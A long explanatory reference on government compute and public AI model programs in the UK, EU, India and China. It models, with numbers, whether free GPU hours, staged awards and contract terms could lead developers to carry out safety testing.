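# Public compute, public AI models and the incentive to invest in safety

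## What public compute and public model programs are

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government pays for and gives to users it chooses, either on its own machines or by subsidising time on private ones. University researchers are the main users of most public compute, though start-ups, hospitals and public agencies can apply to some programs. A public model is an AI model built mainly with public money or on public machines. It is usually called a sovereign model when the stated aim is independence from foreign suppliers.

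Governments bought many of the first supercomputers for defence work, weather forecasting and climate research. Programs aimed at AI are recent. The UK's AI Research Resource dates from 2023, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The European Union changed its supercomputing law in 2024 to let AI start-ups train models on its machines. In the United States, a pilot version of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). All of these programs hand out something scarce, so governments can ask for something in return. That doesn't mean they ask for safer AI, or that asking changes anyone's behaviour.

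### Why universities, small firms and governments run short

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until its outputs improve. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) traces the growth in parameter counts from about 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 a year later and 540 billion in Google's PaLM (2022). Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. No single chip can finish a large training run in a useful time, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster.

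Two units recur in this field. A GPU hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and most programs hand out compute in GPU hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and lawmakers often use the total number of FLOP in a training run as a measure of a model's scale. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second.)

The chips are expensive because few companies can make them and many buyers want them. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the usual supply chain: Nvidia designs a chip, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes it, and it ends up in a data centre that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon owns or controls. Universities cannot outbid those companies. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power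 online. The research group Epoch AI, which counts notable AI models, found that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024 and academia produced none.

The size of public awards illustrates the gap. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), a competition the UK's national research funder ran this summer, let teams ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours. Four chips of the same speed, running day and night, would take about seventeen months to deliver the smallest award and about forty years for the largest.

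Small companies face the same prices. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, can pay them. Davies and Vipra argue that researchers leave universities for the places that have compute, which weakens independent research and outside assessment of companies' models. This matters for safety because outsiders can check less without compute. Nagar and Eaves give an economic reason for the state to step in. Much of what universities and non-profits produce is a public good. Anyone can use a published finding, and its author cannot charge for most of the benefit, so private funders spend too little on the inputs.

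Most governments are also short of compute, and not only because of cost. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues note in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) that US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. They found public information on 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", Nvidia's term for ready-made AI data centres. They think such purchases often change how a country depends on foreign companies without ending that dependence.

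Policymakers and experts interviewed by Davies and Vipra said that many users need only a small cluster but a lot of technical help. Free computing also doesn't reach everyone equally. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of shared national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

### Four ways of providing compute

Davies and Vipra sort public compute into four types in their work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI. The most important difference for safety is who controls the machine once a project is running.

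General-purpose machines serve many sciences. The standard example is the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, which are used for work ranging from weather forecasting to COVID-19 research. A rule about AI models would apply to only some of their users.

AI-focused machines consist mostly of GPUs and have staff who know AI software. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the main machine of the UK's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Nearly everyone on such a system is building or using AI, and the public operator can see what each user is running and stop it.

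Decentralised networks spread smaller facilities across regions. Chinese cities, for example, have launched more than 30 computing centres, according to Nagar and Eaves. Davies and Vipra found in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) that terms of access vary from place to place. A national safety condition would therefore have to be applied through many local offices.

Under market subsidies, private companies still own the machines. In the IndiaAI Mission, an approved user picks a chip or cloud service from a commercial provider and the government pays part of the bill. The government can stop paying, but it cannot switch off the machines. Davies and Vipra warn that schemes of this type may simply enrich the companies that already dominate the market.

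Real programs mix these forms. Davies and Vipra class the US pilot as AI-focused provision, yet it combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. It also helps researchers use companies' finished models. This can be through structured access, in which the company keeps the model and researchers use or study it through a controlled interface. With open weights, the developer instead publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone can run or alter it.

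The form of provision may influence how much researchers use open-weight models. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of funding and AI use in science, found that credits were associated with less use of these models and direct allocations of infrastructure with more. These are correlations, and scientists who already prefer open models may be the ones who apply for machine time, since they need somewhere to run those models.

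Public models differ from all four families in how much say the government has over the result. While a government has little say in what a fusion laboratory finds using the compute it lends, one that pays for a national language model is closer to a customer and can specify the model's languages, its tests and the terms of its release.

### One allocation, from call to report

In the UK competition, UKRI first publishes a call that sets out its scope, the eligible organisations and the size of awards. The funder can add a condition to the call to rule out a type of project before anyone writes a proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) sets such a condition for the EU's AI supercomputers, under which only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI are eligible.

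Applicants then submit an application. Assessors score some of the answers but not others, such as team details and costs. A funder could also ask for a document at this stage, such as a plan for testing a model before release.

UKRI staff check that the project is eligible, and then each applicant team reviews up to five proposals from other teams. A team that misses the reviewing deadline automatically loses its own application, so UKRI does enforce duties that matter to it. But judging a safety plan takes expertise that these reviewers may lack, since one could be a materials scientist who applied in the same round.

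The reviews sort applications into three tiers. UKRI gives compute to the top tier first and then to the middle tier, with a partial lottery when hours run short. A better answer on ethics therefore helps mainly when it lifts an application from one tier to the next. Very small awards can skip peer review. EuroHPC JU, the European body that buys the EU's AI machines and allocates the EU's share of their time, offers "playground" access to them. It checks these applications only for eligibility and technical fit, which takes at most two working days.

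Winners receive an offer letter with terms, and UKRI treats the first login as acceptance of them, so the letter is the obvious place for a binding promise. During the project, the funder sets usage quotas and can pause the project to make room for urgent national work. On another UK route, UKRI expects applicants to have completed a small trial award. Those who have not are assessed for the first month, and UKRI holds back their full allocation until they show that their work runs and scales. That test is purely technical, but the same mechanism could be used to hold back computing hours until a team submits safety results.

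The last step is a report on results, which EuroHPC JU (2024) required in a 2024 call within three months of the end of an allocation. By then the team has used the compute, so a funder who dislikes the report can do little except refuse the team's next application.

Programs' public terms tend to be vaguest about the later stages. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, coded the terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI models or compute. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or outcome. Only one of the ten was a public agency's compute program and six belonged to AI companies, so the pattern may not hold for government programs. Lavinda also notes that the winner's own university, which the funder does not control, may have to approve the tool before anyone can use it.

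### Three meanings of "safe"

Programs use "safe", "trusted", "trustworthy" and "responsible" for at least three different concerns.

Model safety means preventing an AI system from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Testing whether a model will help someone make a toxin is one example.

Responsible research conduct covers how people carry out a project, including whether they get consent to use patient data, report honestly, and consider bias and who might be disadvantaged. A team can do all of this well and still train a model that gives users instructions for making toxins.

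Research security means protecting research from theft, foreign interference and unauthorised access. It does not cover whether a model is itself dangerous, so a laboratory could have perfect research security and still sell a dangerous model to the public.

The UK call contains two of these under similar names. Reviewers score "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", which is mostly about conduct. An applicant could discuss misuse of a model under that heading, but the wording doesn't require it. UKRI also applies principles of "trusted research and innovation", which deal with due diligence on collaborators, but assessors do not score that part of the form. In its 2024 regulation, the Council of the European Union defined "AI factory" but not "trustworthy" or "ethical", so whoever applies the rule has to decide which concern those words cover.

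### Conditions, criteria and priorities

A safety aim can also enter a program with very different force. Suppose a fictional country, Northland, lends chips to AI developers.

An access condition is something a user must do, or avoid doing, to receive or keep compute. Northland might require every team to test whether its model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and cut off any team that does not.

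A scored criterion is a quality that reviewers score when they choose among applications. Northland might give up to 40 points for scientific merit and up to 10 for a safety plan. A team with 39 points for merit and 3 for a weak safety plan would then beat a team with 31 and 10, by 42 points to 41. The score also doesn't by itself oblige the winner to carry out its plan.

A priority area is a topic that the program favours. If Northland favoured research on detecting deception in AI models, more of that research would probably happen, but the priority would place no obligation on a battery chemist or a chatbot company using the same machine.

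A program can state an aim without making it an award criterion. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) states a focus on "ethical" AI, but its award criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Ethics might still affect eligibility, though it is not scored separately.

### Three possible effects on safety

Public programs could spread safety practice. Researchers who lacked compute could study how models fail, and teams that had never tested a model for dangerous abilities might learn to do so because a program asked them to or offered help. The number of safety projects on a public machine is weak evidence of this effect, since some of them would have found compute elsewhere. Comparing similar teams with and without an award would give better evidence. The UK lottery creates such groups when it chooses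 at random between applications in the same tier, so a later difference in how winners and losers test their models would be hard to attribute to anything but the award. However, the groups would be small, and many of the applicants work on fusion or materials and have no risky model to test.

Public programs could also weaken safety practice. Free compute lets more groups train capable models, including groups with no safety staff, and a government that wants a national champion quickly may reward speed. One poorly safeguarded model trained on public compute would not show that a program had this effect, because the team might have built the same model with private money and taken no more care. The evidence would be stronger if a developer dropped a safety test to meet a program's deadline, or if public models consistently had weaker safeguards than private models of similar ability.

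The remaining possibility is that the state uses leverage, since it holds something developers want and can make safety a condition of access. Davies and Vipra suggest that programs could require safety testing, with input from regulators, though in their interviews the most common requirements were open publication and particular licences. A written rule shows only that a government has tried to use its leverage. The rule may require what users already do, or nobody may check compliance. The clearest evidence that leverage works would be a case where a program suspended a project over a missing safety test and the team then ran the test to get its GPU hours back.

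## When free compute gives a developer reason to accept safety conditions

A team that has lost its GPU hours for not running a safety test will probably run it if the hours are worth more to the team than the test costs. Developers make much the same comparison earlier, when they decide whether to apply to a program with safety conditions. A small model, devised for this reference as an illustration, makes the comparison explicit. Its numbers give rough sizes and aren't meant to predict what any company will do.

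### Accepting a condition and keeping to it

Suppose a program offers H GPU hours at a price q, while the same hours cost p on the market. The developer saves p − q on each hour. In return it must meet a safety condition. C is the cost of complying, which includes staff time and the computing that tests use up. A is the value the developer loses because the condition delays a release or rules out something it wanted to do. Accepting pays if

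H × (p − q) ≥ C + A

C and A include only extra costs. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, or has to by law, pays almost nothing more when a program requires the same tests. It will accept the condition without changing what it does. A condition changes behaviour only if it requires more than the developer already does and still costs less than the subsidy is worth.

Accepting is also different from complying. Once a team has its award, it can save C + A by quietly skipping the tests. If d is the chance that the program finds out, and F is what the team then loses, complying pays if

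d × F ≥ C + A

A generous program can satisfy the first inequality and fail the second, in which case everyone accepts the conditions but few people do the required safety work. The model treats developers as if they cared only about money, but some researchers would run the tests regardless, and others would refuse a condition on principle, however large the award.

### What a million GPU hours buys from a startup

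Nvidia's H100 is convenient to price because it has an active rental market. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure is closer to what buyers paid, and at that price a free award of 1 million GPU hours saves a developer $2.74 million. Some programs cover only part of the bill. Shenzhen's city government pays up to 50% of compute costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A 50% subsidy for the same number of hours would save $1.37 million.

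Estimates of C vary widely. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) priced three standard tests at April 2025 rates. On OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a set of science questions cost $81, a set of hacking tasks $197, and a set of hard tasks for AI assistants $1,265. All three cost about $18 on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. These figures cover only the cost of running the model and exclude the cost of paying people to design a test, interpret the results and fix the problems they find.

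*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats that figure and cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost.

Suppose a startup faces a C of $500,000, near the top of this range. Suppose also that the condition delays its product by two months, and that the product would have earned $100,000 a month. A is then $200,000, and C and A total $700,000. The startup should take the free award, which leaves it $2.04 million better off, and it should take the half-price award too. It should accept the condition for any free award above about 255,000 GPU hours.

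The condition drives away applicants for awards below that size. The smallest award in the UK competition, 50,000 GPU hours, is worth about $137,000 at the H100 price (the UK machines use other chips). No applicant would do $700,000 of safety work to get it, though a team might well spend a few thousand dollars on standard tests. A program that sets the same condition for every award will either require very little of its largest users or lose its smallest ones.

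The market price also changes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then providers had sold out of chips for immediate rental, and a public allocation can be worth more than the listed price when there is nothing to rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a looser market by November 2026. If the price fell back to $1.70, the startup would need an award of about 412,000 GPU hours for the same condition to be worth accepting.

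Demand for free compute is high. The UK's route for startups drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was around 335,000 GPU hours, worth about $920,000 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, which would cover the startup's $700,000. But people request more free hours than they would buy, so many of those hours are probably worth less than $2.74 to the applicants. The number of applicants helps the funder more than the size of their requests, because the funder can offer the hours to someone else if an applicant rejects the condition.

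### Why the award matters so little to a frontier developer

A frontier developer with 100,000 chips uses 1 million GPU hours in ten hours. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $2.74 million award would cover a little over half an hour of spending. The gap opened quickly between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses estimates of $2.1 million for GPT-3's training run and $41 million for GPT-4's, so the award would have paid for all of the first and about a fifteenth of the second.

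The frontier developer also has more to lose from the condition. Suppose a week's delay to a major release costs it $50 million. To make up for that, a program would have to offer about 18 million free GPU hours, which is more than a third of the roughly 48 million that the UK's Isambard-AI can supply in a year of continuous running. If the chips were equally fast, the frontier developer's own cluster could do a full year of Isambard-AI's work in about 20 days.

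A frontier developer might still apply with a small side project. If the safety condition covers only the models it trains on the public machine, accepting it is a small burden. If the condition covers everything the company builds, the company will turn the award down. Either way, the program doesn't test the company's main models.

Governments have stronger ways to influence developers than a discount. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on oversight, so a developer would risk losing the chips themselves. Using 100,000 chips for a year takes 876 million GPU hours, worth $2.4 billion at the H100 price, which is far more than $50 million. But to make that threat, a government needs legal control over chip sales, which a computing program doesn't provide.

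### Releasing the award in instalments

The startup has now accepted its award of 1 million GPU hours. If the program's only sanction is to stop the computing, F is the value of the hours the startup has yet to receive, so it shrinks as the project goes on. The table shows how likely detection must be before $700,000 of safety work is worth doing.

| GPU hours not yet delivered | Value at $2.74 an hour | Chance of detection needed |
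| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | $2.74 million | 26% |
| 750,000 | $2.06 million | 34% |
| 500,000 | $1.37 million | 51% |
| 250,000 | $0.69 million | certain detection is not enough |
| 0 | nothing | certain detection is not enough |

The threat of withdrawing compute weakens as a team uses its hours. This is a problem for model safety because the most important tests require a finished model, and by the time the team has trained one, it has used most of its hours and has the least to lose. A program that hands over all its compute on the first day, for example as credits that it cannot cancel, can never make this threat.

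Instalments help in two ways. Suppose the program releases the award in four parts of 250,000 GPU hours and asks for a quarter of the safety work, costing $175,000, before it releases each of the second, third and fourth parts. The detection chances it needs at those three points are about 9%, 13% and 26%, or somewhat higher if the startup also counts the later safety work it would escape by being thrown out. Instalments also mean that a team can't hide a failure to send its results, because the funder doesn't release the next hours without them. UKRI already holds back hours in this way, though only for technical evidence.

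A false or careless report is much harder to spot. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs tempt companies to get around as much of the EU's AI Act as they can, while heavy fines push them to obey its letter. The same temptation exists here, because a rational team will run the $18 version if a program accepts any test result.

The last quarter of the safety work is still a problem because the program has nothing left to withhold. It could bar the team from future awards, which matters to a university group that applies every year but hardly matters to a startup that has since raised money. Or it could hold back hours the team will need after training to run the model for users. Instalments can also delay the project. If each of three reviews stops work for two weeks, the startup loses another six weeks of sales, which adds about $140,000 to A. A funder could avoid most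 of this delay by reviewing results while the previous instalment is still running.

### Unconditional grants and required safety shares

Free compute can increase safety work even without conditions, but the same chips can also make models more capable. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The paper presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers, in starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A company that divided a million unconditional GPU hours in the same way would add 50,000 hours of safety work and 500,000 hours of capability work.

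The developer may not keep those shares once compute becomes cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competition between developers. In that model, the effect of compute prices on safety depends on whether performance or safety improves faster as developers expand.

A program could require that part of the award go to safety research, but this may not increase the total amount of safety work. Suppose a startup has 1 million GPU hours of its own, uses 5% of them for safety, and wins another million. With no condition on the award, if it still used 5% for safety, it would do 100,000 hours of safety work out of 2 million. If the program required 10% of the award to go to safety, the startup could do all its safety work on the public machine and move its own 50,000 safety hours to capability research. It would still do 100,000 hours of safety work in total.

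A 20% requirement would raise the startup's total safety work to 200,000 hours, because it could no longer meet the requirement by relabelling safety work it would have done anyway. If the 20% rule covered all of the startup's computing, the total would be 400,000. For a university group with no other chips, a rule about the award covers all its computing, so even a 10% requirement would double its safety hours. A frontier developer with 876 million GPU hours a year and a 5% safety share does about 44 million hours of safety work. It could accept a million hours reserved entirely for safety and move a million of its own safety hours to other work.

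Proposals that apply to a whole company avoid this problem, though they usually come without a subsidy. Gan mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. Gan also mentions a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Requiring a safety share also means someone has to decide which work counts. A machine's operator can easily count hours, but deciding which hours went to safety is harder, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the safety share before it knows how safety research works. The regulator loses little by not knowing how productive the research is. But in one set of simulations, not knowing whether the research also speeds up capability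 raises the probability of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points over the best informed choice. That number depends on a scenario Gan built from other people's risk judgments, so it is not a forecast. The results suggest that a funder should worry more about whether its safety projects speed up capability than about picking the most productive ones.

Gan's results on timing fit well with awarding compute in instalments. In the simulations, the best schedule starts with more than a third of compute on safety and then reduces the share, because early safety knowledge lowers the risk from everything built later. The funder also has the most compute hours left to withhold at the start of an award. A program could therefore ask for a lot of safety research early and save its last instalment for tests that need the finished model.

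### The general case for compute as a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so a government can find large clusters, measure their computing power and keep people from using them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues think these properties could improve what they call visibility, allocation and enforcement, though they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

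Visibility, the ability to see who is developing and using advanced AI, raises d in the model. The operator of a public machine knows without asking how many chips a project used and for how long, so a limit on the size of a training run would be easy to police. Usage records are much less useful for checking whether a team tested its model properly.

Allocation means influencing which AI systems get built, when and by whom. A government that gives its compute hours to a group studying deception in models, instead of to a chatbot company, doesn't need to detect broken promises. Allocation is therefore the easiest of the three for a public program, although a recipient with plenty of other compute can still move its own chips to different work.

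A subsidy's main weakness is enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would stop the computing itself, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. Withdrawing an award only raises the developer's price from q to p, and a developer that can pay p carries on elsewhere. Losing the award leaves a developer without compute only if it can't afford to rent any or the market has sold out, as it had in early 2026.

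Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy. Yet small users are the users a public program can influence most. The advice makes sense for compulsory rules that would apply to every laboratory in a country, but it is less persuasive for a condition that an applicant can decline, especially since Sastry and colleagues themselves identify specialised models that need little compute but have dangerous abilities as a weak point of compute governance. A biology group training such a model on 50,000 free GPU hours would probably fall below any legal threshold based on scale, but an inexpensive, targeted condition on its award could still apply to it.

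### Gates on grants and hosting

In *Sovereign AI* (November 2025), Singh and Sengupta, two Accenture employees writing in a personal capacity, recommend that India make all grants and hosting from its public programs conditional on passing "ModelOps gates". ModelOps is the work of running a model after training, including updates and monitoring. A developer would have to publish a card describing the model before releasing it to the public, then keep a log of later changes. High-risk uses would also need an audit for bias and safety.

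The design does well on the first inequality. Cards and logs are cheap, so even a small grant should persuade a developer to accept them, and the expensive audits apply only where the risk is high. However, the gates apply only to public-facing models, so a team that used its grant to build a model for internal use might never have to pass one.

Free hosting makes the second inequality easier to satisfy because it solves the problem of the last instalment. After training ends, a developer still needs chips to answer users' questions for as long as it offers the product. Running fifty chips all year takes 438,000 GPU hours, worth about $1.2 million at the H100 price. A government that provides them free can still threaten to withdraw them after release, when users may report problems that no test found. If the safety work costs $700,000, a 58% chance of detection would be enough. The threat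 weakens if the developer finds enough paying customers to rent its own chips. Withdrawing the chips also can't reverse a release of open weights, since anyone with the hardware can keep running the model.

In Singh and Sengupta's mathematical model, a government divides its budget between data, compute, AI models and "normative alignment", the fit with local languages and values. Nobody in the model can refuse a condition or cheat on one, so it can't show whether the gates would work. Their description of India gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the institutions that would carry out audits are new and have completed few at scale. This would keep d low for the AI models that need an audit.

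They also want India to keep its public GPUs more than 75% busy. An official with that target has a reason not to suspend a project over a missing audit, unless another team is waiting for the chips. Suspending a hosted model is even harder once a hospital or benefits office relies on it. Developers can anticipate this, and if they expect the government to back down, F is close to zero regardless of the contract's terms.

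## The conditions programs set, from application to end of use

To suspend a project, an official needs to show that it has broken a condition. In 2026 British teams could get access to the country's public AI computers through one route for researchers and another for startups. Neither route's published criteria included testing a model for dangerous abilities, but both had other requirements, some of which could include a safety condition with little rewriting.

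### Two routes to the same British machines

The research route is UKRI's competition for up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, for projects lasting six or twelve months. UKRI lists four criteria. A project should fit the call's priority areas and promise credible results. It should be ambitious, new or impossible without the machine. The team should have used GPUs before and show that its research depends on using more of them. The team should also describe the ethical or responsible research considerations the project raises and how it will manage them.

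Fellow applicants judge all four. UKRI also assessed ethics on an earlier route, which closed in January 2026 and offered at most 150,000 GPU hours, but it planned to use two reviewers from the AI and high-performance computing community for that route. The largest award is now more than nine times as large, and the people who assess a project's ethics now probably know less about AI.

AI safety research is an awkward fit for the call's priority areas, which are engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A team studying deception in chatbots would have to apply under the last of these. Yet the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant terms under which the university runs Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. The government's AI Security Institute has priority access, so some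 safety research runs on the machine without competing in the call.

Sovereign AI, a £500 million UK government fund for British AI companies, runs the startup route. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* promises up to 1 million GPU hours per company and lists four core criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and research ambition, and a real need for compute. None of them concerns safety or ethics. "Trust and assurance" is one of six focus areas, so a company that makes testing tools could win compute to build them. Another is dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, and a company working on those takes on no extra duties.

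Startups must go through due diligence before the fund commits public resources to them, and they must comply with the law. UK copyright law is the only law that Sovereign AI mentions by name.

The first recipients work in fields where model safety could matter a good deal. In April 2026 the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced six of them. Twig Bio is training a model to design biological strains for manufacturing. Cursive builds AI agents that keep learning from real-world use, and Cosine makes coding agents for defence and national security. Safety testing was not among the published grounds for choosing these companies, though any of them may test its models carefully.

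In return for the compute, "a number of" the six recipients also gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. Such a right normally requires a company raising money to offer the deal to the holder before accepting an outsider's offer. The government says this ensures that the public captures value from national resources. It can hurt the startup, because outside investors have less reason to spend weeks studying a company if the state can then take the deal. These companies agreed anyway, which suggests that free GPU hours give the state some bargaining power over startups, which it used here to obtain an investment option.

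That option might still help with safety later. If the fund becomes a shareholder, it can press the company about testing long after the GPU hours have run out, when a compute program has nothing left to withhold. However, shareholders also gain when a product ships early, so the fund would have a financial reason to let the company skip a slow safety review.

The Sovereign AI Fund could probably have asked more of applicants. The 67 million GPU hours that startups requested in the first three months equal nearly a year and a half of Isambard-AI's full capacity. In June the fund doubled the compute available to startups, whose plans included frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, and the round has since closed. With that much demand, the fund could have accepted losing a few applicants over an inexpensive safety condition, though they might have included some of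 the best, since a strong company can more easily find compute elsewhere.

### The contract behind the login

A team that wins a UKRI award must also accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* before it can use Isambard-AI. These terms are a contract between the university and the user's institution, and they set far more detailed duties than the call does.

Many of the conditions concern research security. Users must obey British and American export controls, follow UKRI's principles on trusted research, and send or receive data only from locations that the university or UKRI has approved. They also vouch for the accuracy of anything they wrote in a due diligence assessment.

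The contract relies on outside rules for the safety of AI models. Users must comply "where relevant" with the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, and with any UK laws aimed at AI. This adds little to what the law already requires, although it lets the university act without waiting for a regulator when a user breaks the law. Another clause, which requires users to run AI in accordance with government guidance as well as law, may prove more useful. Guidance is not normally binding, but if the UK government published guidance on testing biology models before release, this clause would give Bristol contractual grounds to insist that users follow it.

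Users also agree to share the useful results of their research with the public and not to use the machine commercially. Those terms suit a university group but make little sense for a startup that wants to sell its model, so the companies on the Sovereign AI route presumably have separate agreements. The standard terms allow for this, since the university can agree in writing to projects without a UKRI award. It is unclear whether the startups' agreements are stricter or looser about safety.

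The duty to publish could work against model safety. Suppose a group trains a model that predicts which mutations make a virus spread more easily. The group's most useful result may also be the most dangerous one to publish. Export controls might stop some of it from leaving the country, but the publication clause has no exception for dangerous findings. A funder that added a safety condition would need to decide which duty takes priority.

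The ethical duties in the grant terms in *Schedule 1* apply to "the Project", which means installing and running the supercomputer and expressly excludes the research that users do on it. The terms require approval from the relevant body before any work that needs it can begin, and they give the university a month to report a decision to open a formal misconduct investigation. Users promise only not to put the university in breach of its grant. Their own ethical duties come mostly from the law, their employers and any conditions in UKRI's offer letter.

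One term of the Bristol contract would make a safety condition easy to add. Users may use the machine only in accordance with the project description they supplied. If a team's description included a test for dangerous abilities before release, skipping the test might count as a breach, which would make binding an answer that reviewers had only scored. A team could argue that leaving out a test isn't a misuse of the machine, so a funder that wanted the commitment to be enforceable would be wise to state it explicitly.

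The warranty about due diligence could serve the same purpose. If the questionnaire included a question about how a team tests its models, a false answer would be a breach, and the university wouldn't need to prove that anyone was harmed.

The university can also change the terms while a project is running, as long as it acts in good faith and considers the change reasonable. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms and Policies*, users must then read and accept the new version before they can continue, and the centre records the date. So if researchers found a new danger in a type of model in March, Bristol could require every current user to test for it in April. A funder that could set conditions only in its calls for applications would have to wait for the next group of applicants.

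### EU machines, from AI Factories to gigafactories

The EU's AI Factories are centres that combine AI supercomputers with training and technical support. EuroHPC JU lists three general commitments for their users: acknowledging the machine in publications, contributing to events that publicise results, and submitting a report when the allocation ends. None of these requires a safety test, and a user could meet all three after releasing a dangerous model, though individual calls can add further conditions.

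Users don't pay for access, so payment can't be the reason for the absence of conditions. The general commitments add nothing to the AI Act, which applies to a company using an AI Factory much as it would if the company had rented its chips.

The rule that only "trustworthy and ethical" proposals are eligible could keep dangerous projects out, but EuroHPC JU's processes give few opportunities to apply it. On the science route, which awards machine time for six months, reviewers don't score ethics. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* offer companies three sizes of access, the largest for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours. The smallest, described in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), has no competitive selection, so the two-day eligibility check is the only chance to ask whether a project is trustworthy.

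Gigafactories will be much larger. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines them as facilities that can handle very large AI models from development to mass use. The EU wants seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). None exists yet under the scheme. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) opened in July and remains open. After an extension, its final listed deadline is 4 February 2027.

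The EU's funding plan for gigafactories limits what it can demand from their users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that each will cost at least €4–5 billion, and quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The EU will cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or buy access time of the same value. One or more member states must at least match that contribution. Each then receives access time in proportion to its contribution.

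If the EU paid the full 17% and the member states matched it, public bodies would control 34% of the machine's time and the private consortium the other 66%. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board sets the conditions for the EU's 17%. Any safety condition the Board set would not cover the other 83% unless the member states adopted the same rule and the consortium agreed to apply it to its own customers. A developer that disliked the condition could try to buy time on the same chips from the consortium.

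The regulation gives public bodies strong powers over security. A public governance body must approve in advance any access agreement with foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. It must also approve major changes of ownership and any significant change in a gigafactory's strategic purpose. Each year the organisation hosting the machine must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the EU's access time. The article on gigafactories provides no equivalent power over models with dangerous abilities and doesn't require users to test their models. The criteria for choosing a consortium include "trustworthiness", but as a quality of the facility's service.

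The EU may also give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models, chosen through an EU-wide competition. Public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe must then be able to use the results. A team could therefore be required to make its model widely available without being required by this article to test it first. The Governing Board could add a testing requirement without a new law, because the regulation already lets it set the conditions for the EU's share of computing time.

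### Vouchers and model registration in China

Davies and Vipra found in 2024 that several Chinese cities give AI startups and researchers vouchers that cut the price of computing by 40–50%. Provinces and cities run their own schemes and set local requirements, so what a developer can get depends partly on where it is based. Davies and Vipra also list registration of large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, as a condition of access in China.

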